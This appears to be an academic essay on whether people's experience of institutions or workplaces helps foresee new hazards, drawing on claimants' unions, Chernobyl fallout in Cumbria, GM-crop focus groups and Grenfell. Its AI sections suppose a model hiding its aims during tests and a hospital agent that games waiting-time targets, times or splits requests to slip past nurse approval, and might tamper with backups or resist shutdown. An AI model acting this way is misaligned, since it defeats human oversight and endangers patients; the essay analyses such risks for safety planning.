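Claimants' unions, in which people living on state benefits help one another deal with the welfare office, spread in Britain from the late 1960s. Imagine one whose members have met every week for ten years. At first, a member whose payments stopped would assume she had filled in a form wrongly. Then the members began to compare their letters and noticed that the office usually gave way when someone appealed, that few people did, and that a complaint about an official went to the official's own manager. They concluded that the office refused doubtful claims because a wrong payment got somebody into trouble, while a wrong refusal had almost no consequences for the office.

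The members have gone beyond their separate experiences to an account of how the office works. Suppose a company about to release a powerful AI system asks them two questions. Will its laboratory act if outsiders complain that the system is doing something dangerous? Will a very capable model hide its aims while the laboratory tests it?

The members have never seen an AI laboratory, but they have a good idea of what to ask about the complaints. They would ask who reads them, whether that person reports to whoever would have to delay the release, what the laboratory loses by ignoring a complaint or by acting on one, and whether the person who complained can appeal to anybody outside. If the answers are much the same as at the welfare office, the members will predict that the laboratory will record the complaints and carry on. They can predict this even if the complaints concern a danger that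 has never existed, because the prediction rests on the incentives of the people who receive the complaints.

The union could be wrong about how the laboratory would treat complaints. The laboratory's staff might die in the catastrophe that a complaint warned about, which gives them a reason to listen that welfare officials never had. The laboratory might also miss the serious complaint among thousands of mistaken ones, even if everybody there wanted to find it. Standpoint theory can't settle how well people judge a new institution from their treatment by an old one, which is an empirical question. But it gives a reason to consult the union, because how an organisation treats complaints from people with little power over it is close to the theory's usual subject.

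On the second question, a member might say that claimants hide things too. A woman who earns a little cash from cleaning won't mention it to an official who would stop her benefit, and a model under test might be in a similar position. This is a sensible hypothesis that an engineer who has never had to hide anything from an official might be slower to think of. But the comparison depends on much that the company still needs to find out, including whether the model has aims at all, whether it can tell a test from ordinary use, and what its training has rewarded. The member knows why people conceal things, but she may be doing what Hester calls assimilation, fitting an unfamiliar machine into her idea of a frightened claimant.

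Tilton's reasons for expecting an advantage help explain the difference. The members have years of evidence about how officials treat complaints and none about the inner workings of AI models. Their experience contradicts what the welfare office says about itself, but not what the company says about its model. They had a stronger incentive than the officials to understand the office, but they may have no stronger incentive than the engineers to understand the model, because a model that escaped human control could harm the engineers as much as the claimants. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the members to answer the second question better than anyone else. A vote might not help either, because there is no reason to think that each member is more likely than not to be right.

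Standpoint theorists usually claim an advantage only for understanding oppression. Cardiff University's account of the thesis covers questions such as what causes oppression and how people can resist it. Tilton is wary of fixing the limits in advance and agrees with Wylie that researchers have to find out where marginalisation helps. Harding thought that starting from marginalised lives could improve the natural sciences as well as the social ones. So researchers might discover that claimants are unusually good at predicting deception by AI models, but they would need to test this, because none of the three theses implies it.

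The two questions also overlap. If the laboratory's tests suggest that the model is hiding something, somebody has to decide whether to repeat the tests, tell the regulator or release the model anyway. The union members could not interpret the test results, but they would have a fair idea of what can happen to a report that nobody in charge wants to read.

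## How knowledge of a setting helps trace a new hazard

The claimants' union could predict how a laboratory would treat complaints because its members knew how officials behave. People who work in a place also learn how it runs, including which forms nobody reads and which checks staff skip when the ward or the farm is short-handed. They can learn this without suffering any harm. If such knowledge helps them work out what an unfamiliar hazard would do in a familiar place, then, contrary to premise 1, harms already suffered are not the only distinctive source of a community's knowledge. The best-known example comes from sheep farming.

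### Fallout on the Cumbrian fells

The Chernobyl nuclear reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The radioactive cloud travelled about 4,000 km and met almost no rain. Six days after the accident, according to *The Golem at Large* (2002), thunderstorms washed radioactive material from the cloud onto the British uplands, including caesium, which sheep took in with the grass.

The government at first assured the public there was no health risk. On 13 May officials measured 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the high grazing land of north-west England. The limit was 1,000. On 20 June the agriculture ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria for three weeks, expecting the contamination to fall quickly. It then extended the ban indefinitely. The Food Standards Agency lifted the last restrictions on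 British sheep farms in 2012, 26 years after the accident.

The forecast was wrong because it assumed caesium would behave in fell soils as it does in clay soils. Caesium binds to clay, so plants in most lowland fields soon stop taking it up. Fell soils are acid and peaty, with little clay, so the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating contaminated grass. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical review of research on how local people respond to science, accepts that the official advice rested on a false model of caesium in upland soils.

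In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne studied how the farmers responded to the scientists' advice. Many of their objections were about farming. Officials suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner grass in the valley, but the farmers replied that this grass was scarce and that they needed it to feed the flock later in the year. When advisers proposed straw instead, the farmers said no sheep would eat it. One complained that the experts seemed to think he could wave a handkerchief from the bottom of the fell and the sheep would come running.

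The farmers also criticised an experiment in which scientists spread bentonite, a clay that binds caesium, on fenced plots to see whether it reduced contamination in the sheep kept there. The farmers pointed out that fell sheep normally range over open land and would do badly in pens, so the scientists would learn little about a real flock. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reasons.

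Waldman's *The Physicist and the Shepherd* retells the case as a contest between forecasts, in which the physicists said the contamination would last three weeks at most and the farmers, who knew no nuclear physics, said it would last years. The disputes about pens and fodder are stronger evidence of what the farmers knew than these forecasts. Any farmer could have told an official that fell soil is nothing like lowland clay, but seeing why this mattered for caesium also required knowing some chemistry. The scientists could have supplied the chemistry if they had asked about the soil.

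Many farmers suspected that the contamination came from Sellafield, a nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast, where a reactor fire in 1957 had already spread fallout over local farms. Scientists answered that the mix of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. They later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to other sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests. So the farmers were partly right, but this suspicion came from living near Sellafield and distrusting it, and had little to do with knowing sheep. (Wynne's main argument is about how people judge the institutions that advise them.)

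Fallout was not entirely new to the area, because after the fire in 1957 the authorities had poured away milk from nearby farms. But nobody there had lived through a long ban on selling sheep. Farmers knew from ordinary years, when nothing went wrong, that a penned sheep would lose condition. Premise 3 doesn't apply here, because they weren't reasoning from the loss of the milk or any other past harm.

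The example is limited because the farmers' best predictions were about the response to a hazard that scientists had already detected. Contaminated grass looks and smells like any other grass, so without the scientists' instruments the farmers would have sent their lambs to market as usual.

### Where the farmers' expertise ended

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, used the Cumbrian case to ask how far experience can qualify someone to take part in a technical decision. Sociologists had by then shown fairly convincingly that people without scientific qualifications sometimes know things that scientists need. But if sheep farmers can correct a government scientist, it is unclear why journalists, shoppers and everyone else shouldn't do so too. The sociologists had no principled way to decide whom to exclude, which Collins and Evans call the problem of extension.

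Collins and Evans argue that the farmers were a small group of specialists rather than laypeople, because they were experts on hill farming even without formal qualifications. Someone in London who worried about eating lamb had a stake in the decision, and so a political claim to influence it, but knew nothing useful about grazing on the fells. The farmers' expertise was also limited, since it covered sheep, pasture and the farming year but not radioactivity.

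Collins and Evans distinguish two levels of expertise. Someone with contributory expertise, such as a farmer who raises a flock or a physicist who makes measurements, can do the work of a field well enough to add to it. Someone with interactional expertise can't do the work but has learned the specialists' language well enough to discuss the work seriously with them. Collins later tested this on himself. He had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and one of them answered the same set of technical questions. Nine other researchers in the field read both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins.

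In Cumbria, the farmers and the scientists were both contributory experts who needed each other's knowledge, but neither group could follow what the other said. Some of the scientists could have solved this by spending time on a fell farm and learning how it works, without the farmers having to learn physics.

How officials word a question can also determine who seems to be an expert on it. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) write in *Expertise revisited II* that the scientists treated the problem as a question of the half-lives of radioactive isotopes and how they interact with soils and plants. If they had treated it as a question of the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures, the farmers would obviously have belonged in the discussion. Collins and colleagues call leaving them out a technical mistake, assuming that nobody wanted the sheep to stay radioactive. A survey of Cumbrian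 opinion would not have corrected this mistake. They argue that a survey can represent what people want, but an expert's skill lies in responding to changing details, and a delegate without that skill cannot take the expert's place.

Someone still has to decide which experts a problem needs. Collins and colleagues don't trust the public to do it alone, and cite the scare over the MMR vaccine. They don't fully trust scientists either, because those in Cumbria overlooked the farmers. They suggest a mixed group of specialists in the field and social scientists who study expertise. That might work, but the specialists would be much like the scientists in Cumbria, so the group would depend heavily on the social scientists noticing who was missing.

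Different questions about loss of control can require different experts. People who train and study models are the relevant experts on whether a company's model will develop goals of its own. To work out what would happen if a model with such goals were deployed in a hospital, the company also needs people who know hospitals.

### Asking people to imagine AI harms

Several research teams have asked people to anticipate harms from AI, but most of the tasks provide little evidence about this use of experience. They seldom involve a setting the participants know well, and they rarely concern weapons or loss of control.

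*ECHO*, a method for linking flaws in AI systems to the harms they might cause, is a fairly clear example of how knowledge of a setting helps trace a hazard. Its creators wrote 40 short scenarios about biased AI systems in medical diagnosis and hiring. In one, a diagnostic system treated a woman's age as a fixed sign of a risky pregnancy. After an hour's lecture on AI bias and harm, 251 students at two European universities each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms from a list. The harm might fall on a patient, a job applicant, a developer or an institution. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

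The students' choices were sensible. When a diagnostic model was too simple to fit its data well, 80% of the answers named damage to the patient's health. When a company had tested a hiring system on unrepresentative data, 72% named lost opportunities for the applicant. But some students chose violence made possible by technology for scenarios that contained no violence. The statistical evidence was also thin, because each scenario had only about 16 answers, and there was no group of experts to compare the students with.

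The exercise could not have identified a catastrophe, because participants could choose only from the list, and the researchers had removed harms to society as a whole from it. Such harms are hard to trace to a particular decision in a system's development. Most of the students also did not hold the role they were judging. Nearly everyone has been a patient, and many of these students were training to be developers, but probably few had run a hospital. The researchers recommend repeating the study with people who hold each role.

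Writing scenarios gives people more freedom. In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) present a guide to a method in which people imagine how an AI technology could affect their lives and society, so that regulators can spot impacts before they occur. The researchers had already tried the method twice. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), 119 news readers, content creators and technology developers wrote scenarios about generative AI in the news. These groups knew the technology from different sides and expected somewhat different impacts. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 people in the United States wrote short stories about personal chatbots and explained why the effects mattered to them.

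These studies are closer to the Cumbrian case, because a journalist writing about a newsroom can draw on knowledge that a developer lacks. They are still weak evidence about catastrophic risks. A prompt about news or a personal chatbot gives people little reason to write about a pathogen, and nobody has yet checked whether the scenarios based on experience were more accurate than the others.

Fröhling and colleagues compared experts with laypeople and found that the results varied by product. Without help from AI, laypeople traced the consequences of a "griefbot", which imitates a dead relative, and evaluators judged 43% of the resulting risks to be systemic, or able to spread widely through society, compared with only 12% for the experts. For the death app, which would match people who wanted to die with providers of assisted dying, every risk the experts named counted as systemic. Each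 list contained between 7 and 20 risks, so a few different answers would have changed these percentages a lot. The results give no reason to think either group is reliably better at foreseeing far-reaching consequences.

The same study has a better example of how knowledge of a setting helps. The researchers showed seven senior specialists a list of AI-generated risks for the three less developed products, and the specialists added 19 of their own. One asked what would happen if a child told a soft toy that answers science questions that somebody was hurting them. The school and the police might never be told. The AI-generated list included falling innovation and fragmented education markets, but not this risk. To think of it, someone has to know that children confide in toys and that child protection depends on an adult hearing what they say.

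The additions for the death app came closest to catastrophe. The specialists thought local governments might use the app to pressure vulnerable groups, and that it could make eugenics seem normal. Both would be grave harms on a large scale, but they involve people misusing a system rather than losing control of one.

The consequences people foresee also depend heavily on where they start. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, put 40 young chatbot users, most from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams and asked them to trace the consequences of companion chatbots. Five teams began with a list of risks from AI practitioners, and six began with a list from a network of simulated stakeholders. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate risks per team, but the teams that began with the simulated stakeholders' list went on to name an average of 15.9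 later consequences, compared with 10.4 for the others.

The difference was starkest for failures of the AI system itself, a category that includes AI pursuing its own goals as well as more ordinary faults. Teams that began with the practitioners' list named none, while the other teams averaged 3.5. With only 11 teams, the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, the users who named none had read a different list from the users who named several, and they were presumably no less capable of thinking of such failures.

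This makes it hard to compare laypeople's scenarios with experts' priorities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Weapons barely appear in the scenario studies, but the experts rated a list that included weapons, while the laypeople responded to a prompt about chatbots.

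### An AI agent on the wards

An example shows where such knowledge helps. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to cut waiting times. The agent starts trying to improve the recorded waiting times whether or not patients wait less, which nobody intended. Its broad permissions let it edit the waiting list, cancel clinics and move patients between wards. A nurse has to approve its larger changes, but she is busy and the requests look routine. By the time a doctor notices that some of the sickest patients have dropped off the list, the agent has cancelled hundreds of appointments and given the slots to others.

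The hospital's staff can judge part of each step, and another part requires knowledge of the model:

| Step | What staff can judge | What requires knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues an unintended goal | How a hospital could meet a target on paper while patients wait just as long | Whether training has produced such a goal, and whether the agent would hide it during tests |
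| It holds broad permissions | Which systems share a login, and why nobody has restricted it | Whether the agent could get past the restrictions that do exist |
| Busy staff approve its requests | How many requests a nurse can read properly on a night shift | Whether the agent would word or time its requests to get them through |
| Nobody can easily undo the changes | Which treatments can't wait, and how long a ward can run on paper | Whether the agent would tamper with backups or resist a shutdown |

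The first step depends mostly on the model, but staff can still say what the unintended goal might look like in practice. When England set a four-hour target for emergency departments, some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when they came in. A nurse who remembers this knows one way to improve the figures without treating anybody sooner. She can't tell the engineers whether the agent would find it, but she could suggest that they test for it.

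Staff know most about the approvals. Hospital software already interrupts doctors with warnings about drug doses and interactions, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable. But dismissing dozens of pointless warnings a day becomes a habit, and staff know how strong that habit is on their ward, while an engineer who draws a box labelled "human approval" on a diagram may not.

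This knowledge is useful even if nobody can say how likely the agent is to go wrong. Let *g* be the probability that the agent comes to pursue a harmful goal. Let *p* be the probability that its permissions then allow it to act, *a* the probability that staff approve the harmful change, and *u* the probability that nobody can undo it in time, each given that the earlier steps have happened. The probability of harm by this pathway is:

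*P* = *g* × *p* × *a* × *u*

Suppose the managers believe that nurses would catch 80% of harmful requests, so that *a* is 0.2, while the nurses expect to catch only about 10%, which makes *a* 0.9. If the nurses are right, the risk is 4.5 times what the managers think, whether *g* is one in a hundred or one in a million. The nurses can therefore find a serious weakness in a safeguard without knowing *g*, even though the harm it guards against has never happened in their hospital.

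The nurses may still underestimate *a*, because their estimate comes from requests by people and ordinary software that were not trying to fool them. A capable agent with a harmful goal might learn that requests get through most easily just before a change of shift, or might split one alarming change into twenty routine-looking ones. Then *a* would be higher than even the nurses expect, so their experience gives something like a minimum, as with remembered floods.

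Experience can also mislead at the last step. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked computers across the National Health Service in England, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Staff in the affected hospitals went back to pen and paper, so they know how long a ward can manage without its records. But those computers had visibly stopped working, so everybody knew not to rely on them. If an AI agent quietly rearranged the records, the screens would look normal and staff would have no reason to switch to paper.

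Staff in one hospital also can't see how far the problem extends. Their plan for a bad day probably includes sending patients to a nearby hospital, but that plan fails if the other hospital uses the same model and has the same fault. Someone with a view of the whole health service would have to notice this, and would need to know whether separate copies of a model are likely to fail together. One hospital's lost appointments are far from a catastrophe, and local knowledge isn't enough to trace how the problem could become a national one.

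A hospital could test how much the staff's knowledge helps by slipping harmless but wrong requests in among an agent's real ones and counting how many the nurses caught. Before the test, it could ask the nurses and the agent's developers to predict the result. If the nurses' predictions were no better than the developers', this part of the reply to premise 1 would be in doubt. Until somebody runs such a test, the case for the nurses' knowledge rests on an analogy with Cumbria and on the general evidence about alerts.

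Nurses, ward clerks and the technicians who set up logins have this knowledge, and patients have some of it too. Someone with a long illness may know that when an appointment letter doesn't arrive, nobody rings to ask why she missed the appointment. But a person who lives near the hospital and has never spent a night there has little to add about approvals, even though a failure could harm her as much as anyone. Collins and Evans's boundary applies to her as it did to the shopper in London.

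### Weapons and secrecy

The steps of an attack with a weapon also take place in ordinary settings. In outline, the attacker plans the attack, obtains materials, makes the weapon and releases it, and other people then have to detect the attack and treat the victims. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes this as a fairly direct pathway from a capable model to a deliberate release and mass injury.

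Some of these stages take place in settings that people know well. A clerk at a laboratory supplier knows whether anyone checks a new customer's identity when an order is urgent. An emergency nurse knows how many patients with the same odd symptoms it would take before anyone called the public health authorities. Neither needs to understand the weapon to know this. Their knowledge stays relevant if an AI system mainly helps an attacker follow a known route, because the attacker would still face the existing safeguards. In September 2025 the same work found no credible claims that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. If a model did find a new route, it might bypass the clerk.

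Outsiders can add much less here than in the hospital, because much of the relevant information is kept secret for good reason. Defenders could use a public account of the stages at which a model helps most to decide where to strengthen their safeguards, but an attacker could use it to decide what to ask. So the clerk can't learn whether customer checks are the weakest point or a minor one. If she thinks of a way round them, she shouldn't publish it, and a group of clerks can't safely pool such ideas in an open meeting the way the Uber drivers pooled their records.

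Secrecy also prevents people from acquiring interactional expertise. Collins learned to talk like a physicist by spending years among physicists who were willing to talk to him. The people who test AI models for dangerous biological knowledge can't have such conversations with a supplier's clerk unless she has clearance, which few clerks have.

One way round this is to ask narrow questions. An official could ask the clerk how often the supplier skips its customer checks, without mentioning AI or the products that cause concern. The clerk could answer from experience without learning anything dangerous. But the official would already have to know that customer checks were the right thing to ask about. The Cumbrian farmers could explain what was wrong with the experiment because they could see the pens, whereas the clerk would see only the question and couldn't tell the official if it was the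 wrong one.

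## How past treatment by institutions bears on new risks

Tenants, claimants and patients deal with an organisation from outside, so they learn different things about it than the supplier's clerk and the hospital nurse, who work inside one. A tenant may not know how her landlord sets the maintenance budget, but she knows that it took three phone calls and a letter from a councillor to get a fire door mended.

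What people have learned from how an institution treated them can bear on a new hazard, because existing institutions often take on new hazards. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has hardly any record with AI but a long one with wildfires, earthquakes and floods.

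People who have dealt with an organisation can, like the claimants' union, use its record to judge whether its safeguard against a new hazard will fail, even if they know nothing about the hazard. This works only if the organisation handles the new hazard as it handled earlier problems, which is uncertain.

### What Europeans asked about genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) ingredients began to appear in ordinary European food in 1996. In March of that year, the British government admitted that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people through beef. Ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe.

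In a project known as PABE, Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) studied how people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain judged GM crops. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* reports on 55 focus groups with 432 members, who talked for 140 hours in all. Each country had 11 groups, chosen to be as different as possible, such as churchgoers, retired people, parents with young children and people with a scientific education. The researchers tried to exclude farmers, biologists and anyone working in the food or biotechnology industries.

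Except in Germany, recruiters told people only that they would discuss changes in food. For the first half-hour of a typical session, the facilitator asked about food and farming without mentioning genetic modification. The facilitator then introduced the term, defined it briefly and described examples, such as maize that kills the insects that eat it. Near the end, the group heard typical statements from a regulator, a company and an environmental organisation. The researchers provided little information because they wanted to know what people would draw on by themselves.

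Most participants knew little about genetic modification and said so. Some thought the tasteless tomatoes they had been buying for years were already modified. Participants reasoned instead from what they knew about living things (bees fly from field to field), human fallibility (people don't follow every rule) and how institutions had behaved. A summary of the project by Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2002) ranks knowledge of institutions' behaviour as the most prominent of the three.

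Participants often mentioned BSE, along with dioxins in animal feed and, in France, water polluted by Breton pig farms. They described BSE as a typical case, whereas many officials believed that people had trusted regulators until BSE destroyed their trust. Participants said they had learned from it that nobody can foresee every effect of a new product, and that officials call the product safe anyway and act only when a scandal forces them to. They expected the same with GM crops.

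The participants concluded from BSE that if GM maize did cause some harm, officials would be slow to admit it. BSE is reasonable evidence for that. Premise 3 seems to rule out reasoning from a cattle disease to a crop, but the participants' conclusion was about how officials would behave, not about whether GM maize would cause a brain disease.

The groups also asked some good questions, including whether maize that killed pests would kill other insects too, and how soon the pests would become resistant. Marris and colleagues point out that early official assessments left out some questions the groups raised, and that regulators considered them later. Pests have since evolved resistance to modified crops in several countries.

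However, nothing like BSE has come from GM food. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The participants may still have been right about the regulators, because a poor safeguard may lead to no harm if the hazard turns out to be small.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about knowledge. The researchers had listed experience of untrustworthy institutions as a possible influence before they began, so they were looking for it. They also recorded what people believed officials had done in the past, without checking whether those beliefs were true.

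### Questions about purpose and responsibility

Brian Wynne, who directed PABE after his work with the Cumbrian farmers, thinks that treating such discussions as disputes about facts misses much of their content. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), he argues that a public issue involving risk is rarely about risk alone. Officials who assume it is only about risk will conclude that anyone who disagrees has misunderstood the science. People may be asking what a technology is for, who controls it and whether they can depend on the organisations in charge.

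The questions from the focus groups fit this account. Participants wanted to know why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit and who would answer for any unforeseen harm. One asked about the people who had decided to create them, "what vision of the world did they have for later?" Participants accepted that nobody could be certain the crops were safe, and they distrusted officials who seemed to deny this.

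Critics have accused Wynne of romanticising the public. He replies that he never claimed the public knows better than scientists, only that it knows more than they think and knows some relevant things better than they do.

If Wynne is right, some of what people say about AI is not a forecast, so researchers can't score it for accuracy. "Why do we need it?" is a question about what a society should do, so it belongs to the case for people's right to be heard. But "Who will answer for it?" has a factual answer, which affects how likely a safeguard is to fail. A company that would pay for a disaster has more reason to prevent one than a company that could pass the cost to somebody else. A person who asks who is responsible may therefore be identifying an institutional weakness, even if she makes no prediction.

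### What the residents of Grenfell Tower knew

On 14 June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of council flats in west London, killed 72 people. The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned the tower, and the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation managed it. Residents had been warning about fire for years, so the case shows how much knowledge of an institution can help people foresee new risks.

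The best-known warning came seven months before the fire, on a blog by two campaigners, Edward Daffarn and Francis O'Connor. Grenfell Action Group's *KCTMO* (2016) predicted that only a fire with serious loss of life would expose how badly the landlord behaved. It did not say which building would burn. The campaigners gave several reasons for their prediction:

- In 2013 the tower had suffered frightening power surges, which they thought the TMO and the council had covered up.
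- In 2015 a fire at Adair Tower, another TMO block, had put residents in hospital. The London Fire Brigade then ordered the TMO to improve the staircases there and make the flats' front doors close by themselves.
- A decade earlier, someone had died in a fire at the block next to Adair Tower. The campaigners wrote that the TMO had never carried out an instruction to cover the grilles on its escape stairs.
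- Grenfell's residents had received almost no fire instructions beyond advice to stay in their flats, which the campaigners thought would have killed people in a recent fire at Shepherd's Court, a block nearby.

Ten months before that post, Grenfell Action Group's *Grenfell Tower Still A Fire Risk* (2016) had complained about old mattresses and other rubbish piled up at the tower's only exit. The campaigners admitted that residents shouldn't have dumped it there. But if staff could ignore a hazard that everyone walked past, they wondered what "hidden fire risks" there might be in places the public never saw. (The rubbish had gone by the time they published the post, after they complained to a director.)

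Their concerns varied in how closely they matched what happened in 2017:

| Concern before the fire | What happened |
|---|---|
| The landlord neglected fire safety | The public inquiry found years of indifference to fire safety at both the TMO and the council |
| Power surges | The fire started four years after the surges, with an electrical fault in a fridge-freezer |
| Flat doors that didn't close | Some doors stayed open and let smoke into the lobbies |
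| Advice to stay in the flats | The fire brigade kept giving it for almost two hours, and people who followed it died |
| Poor access for fire engines | Unclear; five engines had parked without difficulty in an earlier exercise |
| No say in choosing the cladding | The cladding burned and carried the fire up the building |

The Grenfell Tower inquiry found in 2019 that combustible cladding was the "principal reason" the flames rose so fast, according to The Independent. During a refurbishment that ended in 2016, contractors had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily.

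Daffarn had other concerns about fire safety, but in *First Witness Statement of Edward Daffarn* he told the inquiry, "I was not aware that the cladding materials posed a risk." The landlord had told residents about zinc panels but did not tell them when it switched to something cheaper. He had complained about the cladding, but only because residents had no say in choosing it. A December 2014 draft of a blog post mentioned "cladding" in this context, but he and O'Connor cut the word before they published.

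Other residents may have been more suspicious. The University of Southampton's *Unheeded Warnings* says contractors and managers dismissed fears that the cladding might be flammable, but it does not say who raised those fears or when. Neither of the 2016 posts mentions cladding, and Daffarn's account under oath is better evidence of what the leading campaigners knew.

They were also partly right about cost-cutting. In the December 2014 post, they accused the landlord of planning to fit cheaper, inferior windows, and in 2015 they asked what had resulted from a change of contractor, apparently made to save money. Somebody was cutting costs without residents seeing it, but in a different part of the building.

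Daffarn had asked for the minutes of the refurbishment meetings in October 2014, and the TMO had refused, partly on grounds of commercial confidentiality. He expects that the minutes would have shown him the switch from zinc and that he would have raised the alarm. That is plausible, though easier to see in hindsight. The minutes might have listed the new panels without any note that they burned, and the project's own architects and fire consultants had failed to recognise the danger. The inquiry later found that the manufacturer had deliberately concealed it.

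The fire at Shepherd's Court shows the difference between the two kinds of knowledge. Daffarn saw the burnt flats on his way to the station and concluded that people who stayed put would have died. The London Fire Brigade had the block's exterior panels tested, concluded that they had probably helped the fire spread upward, and warned London councils about such panels in April 2017.

In August 2015 Daffarn complained that the door of an empty flat on his landing wouldn't close. The TMO told him to call the police, and the contractor later insisted that the door worked because someone could pull it shut. On the night of the fire, smoke filled the landing and nearly killed him. A firefighter who searched the landing found a flat door open. Daffarn believes it was probably the same door, and he asked the inquiry to find out.

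Daffarn told the inquiry that his "lived experience" of dealing with the TMO, the council and the contractor had convinced him that residents were at serious risk of a fatal fire. He called this the "logical consequence" of a landlord that did not function. Most bad landlords never have a fatal fire, but he had good grounds for thinking the risk was unusually high. An official who took the warning seriously in November 2016 would have had reason to order an independent inspection of the tower. The warning would have led the inspector to check the doors and the fire instructions, but not to test the cladding.

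### How well the landlord's record supported the warning

The public inquiry largely agreed with the residents about the landlord. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The TMO's relationship with its residents* discusses reports from 2009 that criticised the TMO and recommended improvements. The inquiry found that the same recommendations could have appeared in its own report, and that the TMO showed little sign of change over the following eight years.

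Official approval had been a worse guide. HQN's *Tenant empowerment, toxicity, and tragedy* recounts that in 2008, soon after the TMO was rated "excellent", the council asked Maria Memoli, a retired solicitor, to look into residents' long-standing complaints. Her report the next year made serious criticisms of how the TMO treated residents.

The inquiry was more guarded about Daffarn. It found him an impressive witness but doubted whether he spoke for the wider community, and noted that his language had caused resentment among TMO staff. The November 2016 post calls the TMO a "mini-mafia" and compares its elections to North Korea's. In April 2015, staff decided against meeting a new residents' group because they did not want to give Daffarn a platform, although more than 100 people had attended a residents' meeting the month before. Anyone who judged the warning by its tone would probably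 have dismissed it, as the landlord did.

Other residents were afraid to complain. A fire in 2010 sent smoke into lobbies several floors away and injured the wife of Shahid Ahmed, who chaired the leaseholders' association. He raised fire safety for years afterwards, but a colleague who lived elsewhere signed the letters because Ahmed was so worried about losing his lease. He also avoided the formal complaints procedure because he had no faith in it. An organisation may therefore have few complaints on file because people distrust it.

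### Putting a number on a weak safeguard

Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of arising in any year, and the organisation responsible says its safeguard would fail 5% of the time. The yearly probability of harm is:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

Residents then show that they have reported 50 serious faults over the years and that the organisation left 20 of them unrepaired, a failure rate of 40%. If the same rate applies to the safeguard, the probability becomes:

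0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, or 0.4%

The risk is eight times higher, or one disaster every 250 years on average instead of one every 2,000.

But the residents' 40% could easily be too high, because they report the faults they come across, which are often the ones staff have missed. If the organisation had found and repaired another 150 faults before anyone complained, it would have failed on 20 out of 200, or 10%, and the risk would be only twice the official figure. To get a fair estimate, somebody would have to combine the residents' list with the organisation's repair records and check that the repairs had really happened.

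### Warnings that came to nothing

People remember the Grenfell residents' warning because it came true. The Housing Ombudsman's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report* (2024) describes complaints as an early warning for landlords, and adds that the failings at Grenfell recur throughout the ombudsman's casework. But if many landlords ignore their tenants and hardly any of their buildings burn like Grenfell, being ignored is weak evidence of a coming disaster.

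Suppose 10 of 1,000 tower blocks will have a fatal fire, and residents have given warnings at eight of those 10 and at 297 of the other 990. Newspapers will report the warnings at the eight blocks and forget the other 297. Only 2.6% of the 305 blocks with warnings will have a fatal fire, so someone who took every warning to mean that one was coming would nearly always be wrong. But the rate among the 695 blocks without warnings is only about 0.3%, or two blocks, so a fire inspector who could not visit every block would be right to start with the 305.

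The warnings are useful in this example only because residents give them more often in places that later have a fire. To find the real figures, someone would have to collect warnings before knowing whether fires would follow. Famous cases such as Grenfell can't provide these figures.

Distrust can also be indiscriminate. Someone who expects the worst of every organisation will be right about the bad ones but unable to tell which they are. One check is whether people distinguish between organisations. Members of the PABE focus groups did. They thought that medicines went through stricter testing than food and that doctors would notice side effects, and they cited thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, as a case where doctors eventually had. Marris and colleagues call this an idealised picture of medicine, so the participants may have been too trusting there. Daffarn and O'Connor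 also distinguished between organisations, crediting the fire brigade with preventing a worse disaster at Adair Tower in the same post that condemned the TMO.

The most important objection for AI is that an organisation may ignore complaints and still guard well against catastrophe. Airlines lose luggage and keep callers on hold for an hour, but their planes very rarely crash. Different staff handle the two problems, regulators and accident investigators monitor flight safety much more closely than customer service, and a crash could ruin the company. A passenger can therefore infer almost nothing about the safety of her next flight from ten years of bad customer service.

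At Grenfell the same organisation was responsible for the lifts, the repairs and the fire doors, so a resident had better grounds than an airline passenger for extending her judgement from one to another. In general, one can let *w* be the probability that an organisation's everyday failure rate also applies to its safeguard against the new hazard. With the earlier numbers, the chance that the safeguard fails is:

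0.40 × *w* + 0.05 × (1 − *w*)

For a landlord like the TMO, *w* might be 0.8, which gives a failure rate of 33%. For an airline it might be 0.01, and the rate stays close to 5%. Even if *w* is 0.2, the rate is 12%, more than double the official figure. So a record of ignored complaints can justify some extra concern without proof that it carries over to the new risk.

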